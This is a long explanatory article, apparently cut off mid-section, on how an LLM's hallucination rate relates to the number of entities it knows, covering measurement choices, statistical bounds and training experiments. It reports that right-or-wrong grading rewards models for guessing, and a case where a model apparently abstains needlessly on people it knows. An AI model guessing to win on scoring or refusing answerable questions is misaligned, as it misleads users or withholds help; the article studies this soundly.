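# Does a language model's hallucination rate depend on how many entities it knows, and how can that number be estimated?

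## What it means to know an entity, and what a hallucination rate counts

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It retains many facts from its training and can answer questions about them without looking anything up. It also produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Many of these concern entities, which are specific named things such as people, places, companies, books or diseases. Whether a model that knows more entities hallucinates less depends a good deal on how one defines the number of entities it knows and its hallucination rate.

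Suppose someone asks a model for the dates of birth of three people: the basketball player LeBron James; Scott McGrew, a journalist with a much smaller public record; and Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player whose name comes from an experiment in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which means replying with something like "I don't know". Almost any current model will answer correctly for James. For McGrew, all three outcomes are possible. Brown has no date of birth, so any date the model gives is a fabrication, and it should abstain.

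### Facts, popularity and the long tail

Most work in this field treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) uses the example of Barack Obama (subject), place of birth (relation) and Hawaii (object). A test question gives the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. To find out what a model holds in memory, testers give it no search engine or documents. This is called closed-book question answering.

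Models learn more about entities that people write about more. The best measure of an entity's popularity would be how often the training text mentions it, but counting mentions takes enormous computation, and many developers keep the text private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) therefore used monthly Wikipedia page views, and many later tests use page views, links or similar counts. Page views are a decent but inexact substitute. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that each of 22 models assigns to an entity's name, a rough sign of how familiar the name is to the model. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85.

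Entities vary enormously in popularity. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranked them from most to least popular and divided the list into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. For films, measured by IMDb votes, the most popular group had 767 titles, the next had 4,113, and the last had the remaining 7.5 million. That last group is an example of a long tail, the many entities that each have little written about them.

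### When a model counts as knowing an entity

A model's coverage is the number or share of entities in a specified population for which it correctly answers a specified set of questions from memory. The figure is hard to interpret without a rule for what counts as knowing an entity, a defined population, and a way to tell apart entities that share a name.

Under the loosest rule, a model knows an entity if it recognises the name. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen entities, each to include three particular facts. Software compared each overview with the entity's Wikipedia description and checked the three facts only if the overview fitted. In about 40% of responses from the stronger models, exactly one of the three facts was wrong or missing. Those entities would count as known under a rule that requires only recognition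 or one correct attribute, but not under a rule that requires every attribute to be correct.

Ferrando and colleagues used an intermediate standard. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model might correctly guess some attributes of an entity it knows nothing about. This is a bigger problem for some relations than for others. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that models can often work out a person's nationality from the name alone, or answer "red" to a question about colour, without having memorised the fact. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) instead treats knowledge of an entity as a matter of degree, measured by performance over a set of common questions about it.

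A model can partly know a fact, because it may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to a Google model with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Each time, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave top answers such as "film director" and "actor", and the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the random draws. Across all the questions, the top answer was always correct for 24% of facts and sometimes correct for another 23%. For a further 17%, the correct answer appeared only in the random draws. The model therefore knew 24%, 47% or 64% of the facts, depending on whether knowing a fact means that the top answer is always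 correct, that it is correct at least once, or that any recorded answer is correct.

Stricter rules also vary the wording of the question. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) raises the question of whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that Messi lives in Miami. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from knowing it. Under its definitions, a model stores a fact if it can usually complete the fact when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. The model knows the fact only if it usually answers four separate questions correctly, two in each direction (for instance, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played its first gig). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95–98% of the facts in the test, yet could not recall 25–33% of them unless they worked through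 intermediate steps before answering. So a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is absent from the model. Coverage, as defined here, measures what a model can produce when asked.

The choice of population can matter even more than the rule. Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, held about 118 million entities in August 2025, and Robertson and colleagues note that it under-represents non-English ones. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, drew 10,000 entities at random from Wikipedia article titles. But they kept only articles of at least 2,000 characters with ten or more Wikidata statements, and then had a language model remove entities that were uninformative, ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable. A model will tend to do better on that list than on Wikipedia as a whole. The result also depends on how entities are weighted. A model that knew every film in the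 top two groups of *Head-to-Tail*, and no others, would know fewer than 0.1% of films, but those films received two thirds of all the votes.

When entities share a name, a model may answer a question about an obscure person with facts about a famous namesake, or be marked wrong for a true answer about an entity the question did not intend. One question in the set that Gekhman and colleagues used asks where Benedict is located and accepts only Hubbard County, although several American towns have that name. The usual remedy is to add a detail. Robertson and colleagues give life dates, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)", and Sun and colleagues give a book's year of publication. This does not always work. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a different book with that title, instead of Stuart Woods. Models also confuse namesakes when they are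 given the facts. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) supplied documents about different people called Michael Jordan, among other sets of namesakes, and found that leading models of the time often merged them. Giordano and Razniewski remove ambiguous names, but this leaves a population that is easier than the real one.

### Four ways to count

A hallucination rate can be calculated in several ways from the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained replies on a test. For example, on a test of 1,000 questions, Model A might get 500 right and 200 wrong and abstain on 300, while Model B might get 200 right and 200 wrong and abstain on 600.

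| Rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 50% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 40% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 29% | 50% |

The two models make the same number of false statements, so their overall error rates are equal. Model B has the lower conditional hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly. However, half of the answers model B gives are false, a higher share than for model A, and this share matters to a user deciding whether to believe an answer.

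Papers differ in which of the three error measures they call the "hallucination rate". *Head-to-Tail* uses the term for the overall error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, uses it for the conditional rate, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care assistants. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for wrong answers as a share of answers given. The choice of measure can change how models compare. *HalluLens* reports rates of 45% for GPT-4o and 48% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but the same replies give conditional rates of about 91% and 9%, because Llama abstained on most questions and GPT-4o on very few.

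A short calculation connects the overall error rate to the conditional one. Let c, w and a be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let N be their sum. Multiplying and dividing by w + a gives

w/N = (w + a)/N × w/(w + a).

The first fraction on the right is the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly, which is 1 − c/N, or one minus accuracy. The second is the conditional hallucination rate. Therefore

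overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate.

For model A this is 0.5 × 0.4 and for model B it is 0.8 × 0.25, and both come to 0.2.

The formula is exact, but its counts depend on judgements about hedged and partly correct answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA test, marks an answer as incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if the answer includes "I am not totally sure". The grading instructions for *AA-Omniscience* treat a reply that disclaims knowledge and then suggests two possible names as an abstention. *HalluScore* (2026) puts wrong but openly uncertain answers in a separate class, as errors but not hallucinations. For partly correct answers, such as 25 when the correct value is 24.8, Jackson and colleagues use a fourth grade, which increases the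 denominator of their rate but not the numerator. The formula still holds because these replies count as not correct.

Bang and colleagues also reserve "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt, so a model that repeats a mistake from its training text has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training text, and the rates in the table include both kinds of wrong answer.

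Abstentions are ambiguous as well, because a model may decline to answer a question that it could have got right. If model A declined to answer 100 of the 500 questions it got right, its conditional hallucination rate would fall from 40% to 33%, although it would make just as many false statements. Its measured coverage would fall too. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) points out that these needless abstentions are hard to count, because doing so requires an independent way to establish what the model knows, but they do seem to occur. When Giordano and Razniewski asked GPT-5.4 to list everything it knew about each of 100 people, it returned an empty list for 32 of them, twice as many as in any other category of entity. They suspect the cause is deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training, rather than ignorance. The wording of the prompt also matters. Sun and colleagues found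 that explicitly inviting the answer "unsure" considerably reduced wrong answers.

### Two questions in one

The formula separates two possible effects of greater coverage. Greater coverage reduces the number of questions a model cannot answer, because on a fixed set of questions, each additional correct answer leaves one fewer for the model to get wrong or abstain on. Whether it also changes how the model responds to the questions it still cannot answer remains open, and the formula does not settle it.

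A model's overall error rate depends on both its accuracy and its conditional hallucination rate. Suppose further training raises model A's accuracy from 50% to 75%. If its conditional hallucination rate stays at 40%, its overall error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If the conditional rate doubles to 80%, the overall error rate stays at 20% despite the extra knowledge. Learning more entities could plausibly move the conditional rate in either direction. A model that knows many entities might be better at detecting an unfamiliar one, or it might mistake an unfamiliar name for a familiar one because it has seen so many similar names.

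Models with similar coverage can behave differently. In the tests by Robertson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a fitting overview for 38.8% of entities. Llama abstained on 31.2% of all entities and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Something other than coverage must explain that gap, but comparing one pair of models from different companies cannot rule out a separate effect of coverage.

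Conditional rates are also hard to compare across models because each model has a different unknown set, the questions it does not answer correctly. A model with wide coverage will mostly miss questions about rare entities, while a weaker model will also miss questions about fairly well-known ones. Two models' conditional rates could therefore differ only because they are computed over different questions. One way to avoid this is to ask every model about invented entities with plausible names, since these belong to every model's unknown set. A model's fabrication rate is the share of these questions that it answers instead of abstaining.

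## What statistical theory predicts

Some theoretical work starts from the training text instead of the finished model. It estimates how much the text leaves out and uses that estimate to derive a minimum rate of false statements. The result bears on coverage, but indirectly.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone draws 1,000 statements at random from a large source, such as all the birth dates that newspapers print. Famous people's dates appear repeatedly, but 200 of the statements appear exactly once. The probability that the next statement drawn will be new is called the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of statements seen exactly once by the sample size, which here gives 200/1,000, or 20%.

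The estimate works because a statement picked at random from the 1,000 can be treated as if it had just arrived. It does not appear among the other 999 only if it occurred once, and the chance of picking such a statement is 20%. The estimate holds however common or rare the statements are, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

The missing mass is a probability, so it does not give the number of unseen facts. The 20% could be spread over a thousand of them or a billion. Counting them requires a further method, such as the smoothed version of Good–Turing that researchers use to estimate how many items a model knows.

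### A minimum rate of false statements

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used the missing mass to prove a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody can work out from other facts. An example is whether a particular person ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. The bound doesn't cover facts like 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

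In this deliberately simple setting, the model produces statements without a prompt. Each training document contains at most one fact, every training statement is true, and plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source.

The bound also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model produces with equal probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average frequency in the source. A model can be calibrated without knowing much, since one that gives every possible statement the same probability is calibrated. Miscalibration measures how far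 a model is from this standard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate here is the share of generated statements that are false. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by n, the number of those documents. s describes how rare facts are, with at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood. Whoever applies the bound chooses δ, the accepted risk that it fails.

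Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, M = 20% and δ = 1%. The square-root term, which allows for chance variation in the sample, is 19.6 percentage points for 1,000 documents, enough to cancel nearly the whole bound, but 0.6 points for a million. The term with s is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which is negligible if there are a million falsehoods per fact. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 82 points, so the bound is useless at this level of confidence.

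To see why the bound holds, suppose unseen statements make up 20% of what the source produces. A calibrated model must then give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. The training data doesn't show which of them are true, and almost all are false, so nearly the whole 20% falls on falsehoods. A model that repeated only its training statements would avoid these errors, but it would give those statements 100% of its probability when they make up only 80% of what the source produces. Its miscalibration would be at least 20 percentage points, and the bound would drop to zero.

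Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be much higher in general. They construct a model that produces a random memorised fact 80% of the time and a random unseen statement 20% of the time. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

Real models can do worse than the bound, because it covers only one cause of error. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, so few of them should occur only once in the training data, yet early chatbots were known for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason.

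### Testing the bound and its assumptions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on models small enough to control closely, starting with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 IMDb film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. The researchers changed how unevenly the training records repeated, which varied the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

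The slope of one half is compatible with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the share of facts seen once. Using that share to predict the hallucination rate would still have given an answer wrong by a factor of two.

Miao and Kearns then kept that share fixed and repeated some of the training examples. In some runs, the rate of false records fell by half when they counted 312 of 5,000 records twice. When they repeated every record equally, the effect disappeared because this restored the original proportions.

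They also fine-tuned four older, small language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In T5-Small, with 28% of facts seen once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level with the repetition and kept improving slowly without it, so hallucination fell without the model learning more facts. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%.

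Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that whether miscalibration reduces hallucination depends on the kind of miscalibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. In their setting, all training statements are true, so a model with an innovation rate of zero cannot hallucinate. If the rate is above zero, the model almost certainly hallucinates, calibrated or not, and nearly all of its new statements are likely to be false. Miscalibration therefore helps only when it moves probability away from unseen statements. Miao and Kearns think repetition worked in roughly this way, by making their models more confident about facts they had already learned.

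Das and Srivastava also remove the earlier theorem's assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough, which leaves open the possibility that more data could end hallucination. The new bound does not weaken as the text grows, but it divides the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the largest number of facts the source can contain. If K is a million and the missing mass is 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00002%. The result settles the question in principle, but the bound is too small to be useful as an estimate.

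The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is the most doubtful one for real entities. It fails for nationalities, because a person's name often indicates their nationality. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. For every false statement (a hallucination) a model produces from the frontier, it should produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true ones (discoveries). If α and β are both one half, it should make one discovery per hallucination.

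In their experiments, models proposed chemical formulas and DNA changes with specified properties. Training sets with more facts seen once led to more correct proposals that were not in the training data. The share of facts seen once is therefore better read as a guide to how far a model goes beyond its training data. How much of this new output is false depends on the kind of fact. Nearly all of it is false for birthdays, but much less is false for nationalities.

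### From judging answers to producing them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extends the theory to models that are asked questions and can decline to answer. Its main step is to show that producing valid answers is at least as hard as judging whether an answer is valid.

They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn evenly from all E possible errors. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a response if its own probability of producing that response is above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem, in its version without prompts, is

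error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − miscalibration,

where V is the number of valid responses and miscalibration now has a weaker definition, based on that single threshold.

The factor of two arises because each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces any error it wrongly accepts with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. If the model wrongly rejects valid responses that make up a large part of the real text, calibration requires it to put equally large probability on responses below the threshold, and most of those are errors.

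For example, a person's birthday has 365 possible dates, of which 364 are errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore judges all the errors correctly and all the valid examples wrongly, a misjudgement rate of 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

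Applied to arbitrary facts, the method yields a new version of the bound from facts seen once. With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where N is the number of training examples, S is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/E is about half a percentage point, so the bound is useful where the 2024 version was not. With a billion training examples, the term with N is another half point. If S is 20%, a calibrated model must therefore be wrong at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with national capitals, which models rarely get wrong because all of them appear many times in the training text.

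The theorem gives a lower bound on errors as a share of all responses, counting abstentions as valid responses. It assumes that each question is asked as often as it appears in the training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly miscalibrated, abstaining far more often than the training text does.

Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, naturally produces calibration. If a model gave too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities up slightly would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the imbalance. Later training can undo this. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

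*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, preprint version) therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. In its example, a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers never hallucinates if it answers only what these cover and otherwise replies "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

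Finished models could easily avoid inventing answers by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that they still invent them because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but makes many more errors.

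A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, and this simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

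Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on four models from late 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

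The experiment shows that a developer who chooses between models by accuracy would reject a safeguard that works. It does not measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from such choices. The negative scores suggest that incentives are not the whole problem, because these models guessed too much even when the question stated the penalty.

### What follows for coverage

These bounds don't include the number of entities a model knows. One training text might contain a million statements about 100,000 people, and another a billion statements about 100 million people. If 20% of the statements in each occur only once, the minimum error rate is about the same for both, although a model trained on the larger text could know a thousand times as many people. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed distributions, a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once even as the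 dataset grows. Larger texts add information about entities already mentioned, but they also introduce new, obscure ones. The minimum error rate can also fall while the number of entities stays the same, because repeating existing statements lowers the share that occur only once.

The bounds do not apply directly to a fixed list of test questions unless the list reflects how often each subject comes up in the training text. A test that concentrates on obscure people will reveal far more gaps in the model's knowledge. The theory does not cover invented entities, because no true text about them exists to sample from.

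The theory also makes a prediction about the conditional hallucination rate, but only for base models. A calibrated base model asked about an arbitrary fact it has never seen should abstain about as often as abstentions appear in similar places in its training text. If abstentions are rare there, the conditional rate will be close to 100% however many entities the model knows. Right-or-wrong grading pushes later training towards the same result, because guessing is the best strategy at every level of knowledge. A model's ability to tell known facts from unknown ones matters only when wrong answers incur a penalty.

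Knowing more may make it harder for a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the preprint, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident it should be. The example is not experimental evidence, and a small model may guess anyway. But it suggests that recognising these limits could be easiest for a model that knows nothing about a subject and hardest for one that knows part of it, so the conditional rate need not rise or fall steadily as coverage grows.

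## Experiments in which the training facts are known

When a released model gives a wrong answer, outsiders usually can't tell whether the correct fact was missing from the training text, the model saw it but didn't retain it, or the text itself contained the mistake. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that even with access to all the data, it is hard to estimate how common a particular fact is because modern training sets are so large.

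Some researchers train models on facts they have selected or made up. They know exactly what each model could have learned, and they can change the number of facts without changing the model's size.

### Models trained only on database facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on triples from Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. The training text consisted only of these triples, with markers in front of each subject, relation and object. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The smallest dataset had about 6.5 million triples, the next 65 million and the largest 556 million. Each triple appeared once per pass through the data, and the longest runs made 200 passes.

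The researchers also set aside 19,311 triples about subjects that no model saw in training. They separated the data by subject so that a model could not, for example, learn a person's date of birth and use it to work out that person's age in the test.

In the test, a model received a subject and a relation and had to supply the object. Its answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects the database lists for that pair. For an album with ten tracks, any of the ten titles was correct.

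These models were not trained to abstain, so every answer was either right or wrong. Their hallucination rate is their overall error rate, and their conditional hallucination rate is 100% by design. The experiment shows what determines how much a model knows, but it cannot show whether knowing more makes a model more likely to guess.

On a fixed dataset, larger models hallucinated less, and so did models trained for longer. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to the lowest rate for their size, whereas developers usually train on most text only once or a few times. Even the largest model, after the longest training on the smallest dataset, was wrong on about 5% of the triples it had seen. Hron and colleagues calculate that getting the rate down to 5% takes a model about ten times larger than the usual guidelines of the time recommended for that amount of text.

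Adding facts raised the hallucination rate when model size and the number of passes over the training data stayed the same. Learning one album's track list doesn't help a model predict another's, so ten times as many triples means roughly ten times as much to memorise. More data usually improves a model's predictions on ordinary text, because documents share grammar and repeat many of the same facts, whereas triples have much less in common.

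A model's hallucination rate can rise in this way even as it learns more facts. Suppose a model retains 95% of 6.5 million triples. It knows about 6.2 million facts and is wrong on 5% of questions about its training data. If the same model retained 60% of 65 million triples, it would know 39 million facts but be wrong on 40% of the questions, because they would cover ten times as many triples.

On triples about unseen subjects, no model's hallucination rate fell below 50%. Many of these facts, such as dates of birth and track titles, are arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense. The correct answers presumably came from relations with more predictable objects. Very long training worsened performance on unseen subjects.

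The hallucination rate also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its output. At a temperature of 1, the model draws answers according to the probabilities it gives them, and at 0 it always takes the most probable option. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the best model's hallucination rate on its training triples from about 5% to about 1.5%.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each question and measured precision, which is one minus the hallucination rate, and recall, which is the share of the correct objects that appeared at least once. Lower temperatures gave higher precision and lower recall. At a temperature of 0 all 16 answers are the same, so the model can name only one author of a paper that has four. The measured hallucination rate differs by a factor of three between the two temperature settings, even though the model's stored knowledge is the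 same.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to spot wrong answers. Detection scores were lower for larger models, and they conclude that larger models' errors are harder to detect. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because their score, the area under a precision–recall curve, depends on how common errors are. A detector that flags answers at random would score about 0.5 if half the answers were wrong and about 0.05 if 5% were. Larger models made fewer errors, so their detection scores would have tended to fall even if each error had been just as easy to recognise.

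### How many entities could fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people to measure how much knowledge a model can hold. They counted knowledge in bits, where k bits are enough to pick one of 2^k equally likely options.

Each person had a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a degree subject (100), an employer (263) and a pronoun (2), all picked at random. One person's details therefore contain

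log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but the employer determined the city, so it added no information. The model must also learn which names exist. If N people have names from a pool of N₀, this adds about log₂(N₀/N) bits per person. The pool here had 160 million names, so with 10 million people this adds 4 bits per person.

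A model can learn a fact partially, so the calculation subtracts the remaining uncertainty. Naming an employer takes about 8 bits. If the model gives the right employer a probability of one half, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the other 7 bits count as learned. The model's capacity ratio is the total number of bits learned divided by the number of parameters.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the ratio peaked at slightly over 2 bits per parameter for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and no model exceeded 2.3. Models learned almost all the facts if the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

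The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 with random labels. In all these experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from what they know.

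These figures give a rough upper limit on how many people a model with 7 billion parameters could know. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 14 billion bits. If it used all of them for biographies and none for grammar, code or anything else, and each person took 47.6 bits excluding the name, it could hold about 294 million people (14 billion ÷ 47.6). If it also had to learn which names exist out of a pool of 10 billion, the limit would be about 265 million.

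Less favourable training reduces the limit sharply. In some runs, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much text that contained nothing useful. Applying their results to the same 7-billion-parameter model, again with names costing nothing, gives these limits:

| Appearances of each fact | Other text | Bits per parameter | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 | 294 million |
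| 100 | none | 1 | 147 million |
| 1,000 | seven times as much | about 0.8 | 113 million |
| 100 | seven times as much | about 0.05 | 7 million |

The last figure recovers to about 74 million if every biography starts with a marker of its source, similar to a web page's domain name. The models learned to memorise text with the marker without any instruction to do so.

An estimate based on real facts falls within the same range. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) calculates that a model would need a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata's roughly 15 billion triples in 100 passes over the data. At that ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 105 million triples, or 17.5 million entities with six facts each.

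The limit depends heavily on its assumptions. Real attributes are often predictable, so they take fewer bits to store. A model that stored only one fact per entity could cover many more entities. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the highest figure in the table would be 529 million.

Limited capacity also doesn't explain every gap in a model's knowledge. Hron and colleagues' largest model had about 250 parameters for each triple in the smallest dataset. At 2 bits per parameter, that is about 500 bits, which should be ample for one fact. Its 5% error rate probably had more to do with random sampling and limited repetition than with a lack of space.

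### Confidence about people the model has never seen

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on similar biographies and tested them throughout training on people who were not in the data. A model with no information about a person should base its predictions on general frequencies, such as how common each birth city is.

Early in training, the models did roughly this for everyone. Once they began to learn facts about particular people, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people they had never seen. They were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, and further training could use this difference to teach them to abstain. The experiment shows when overconfidence begins, but not that a model that knows ten times as many people is more overconfident.

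A model can learn to abstain during its initial training if the data includes examples of abstaining. For *It's All Training* (2026), the developer PleIAs and academic partners trained models entirely on synthetic text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In the part of the data meant to teach facts, about 20% of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply. The largest model abstained on 20% of the entities in its training articles and on 67% of entities from 600 other Wikipedia articles. OLMoE, a model with a similar number of active parameters trained on web text, abstained on 7% of the entities from those other articles.

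This does not show that low coverage makes models more cautious, because OLMoE had probably read about many of the 600 entities and its training differed in other ways. The PleIAs model had learned to recognise many of the gaps in its knowledge, but not all of them. When it did describe an unfamiliar entity, 38% of the claims the researchers could check against Wikipedia were false, compared with 18% for familiar entities.

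### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of example questions and answers. If some of the answers contain facts the model does not know, it may learn to answer regardless of what it knows.

Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in fine-tuning sets of equal size. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, but when training ran for 50 passes, the model learned them and got worse at questions it could previously answer. After fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% at the end. The damage extended to relations absent from the fine-tuning set, so learning where places are, for instance, could harm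 answers about who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. But a model that always answers will also make more errors if it forgets facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence of forgetting. When they repeated the experiment on newer models, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning set fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. They then taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes.

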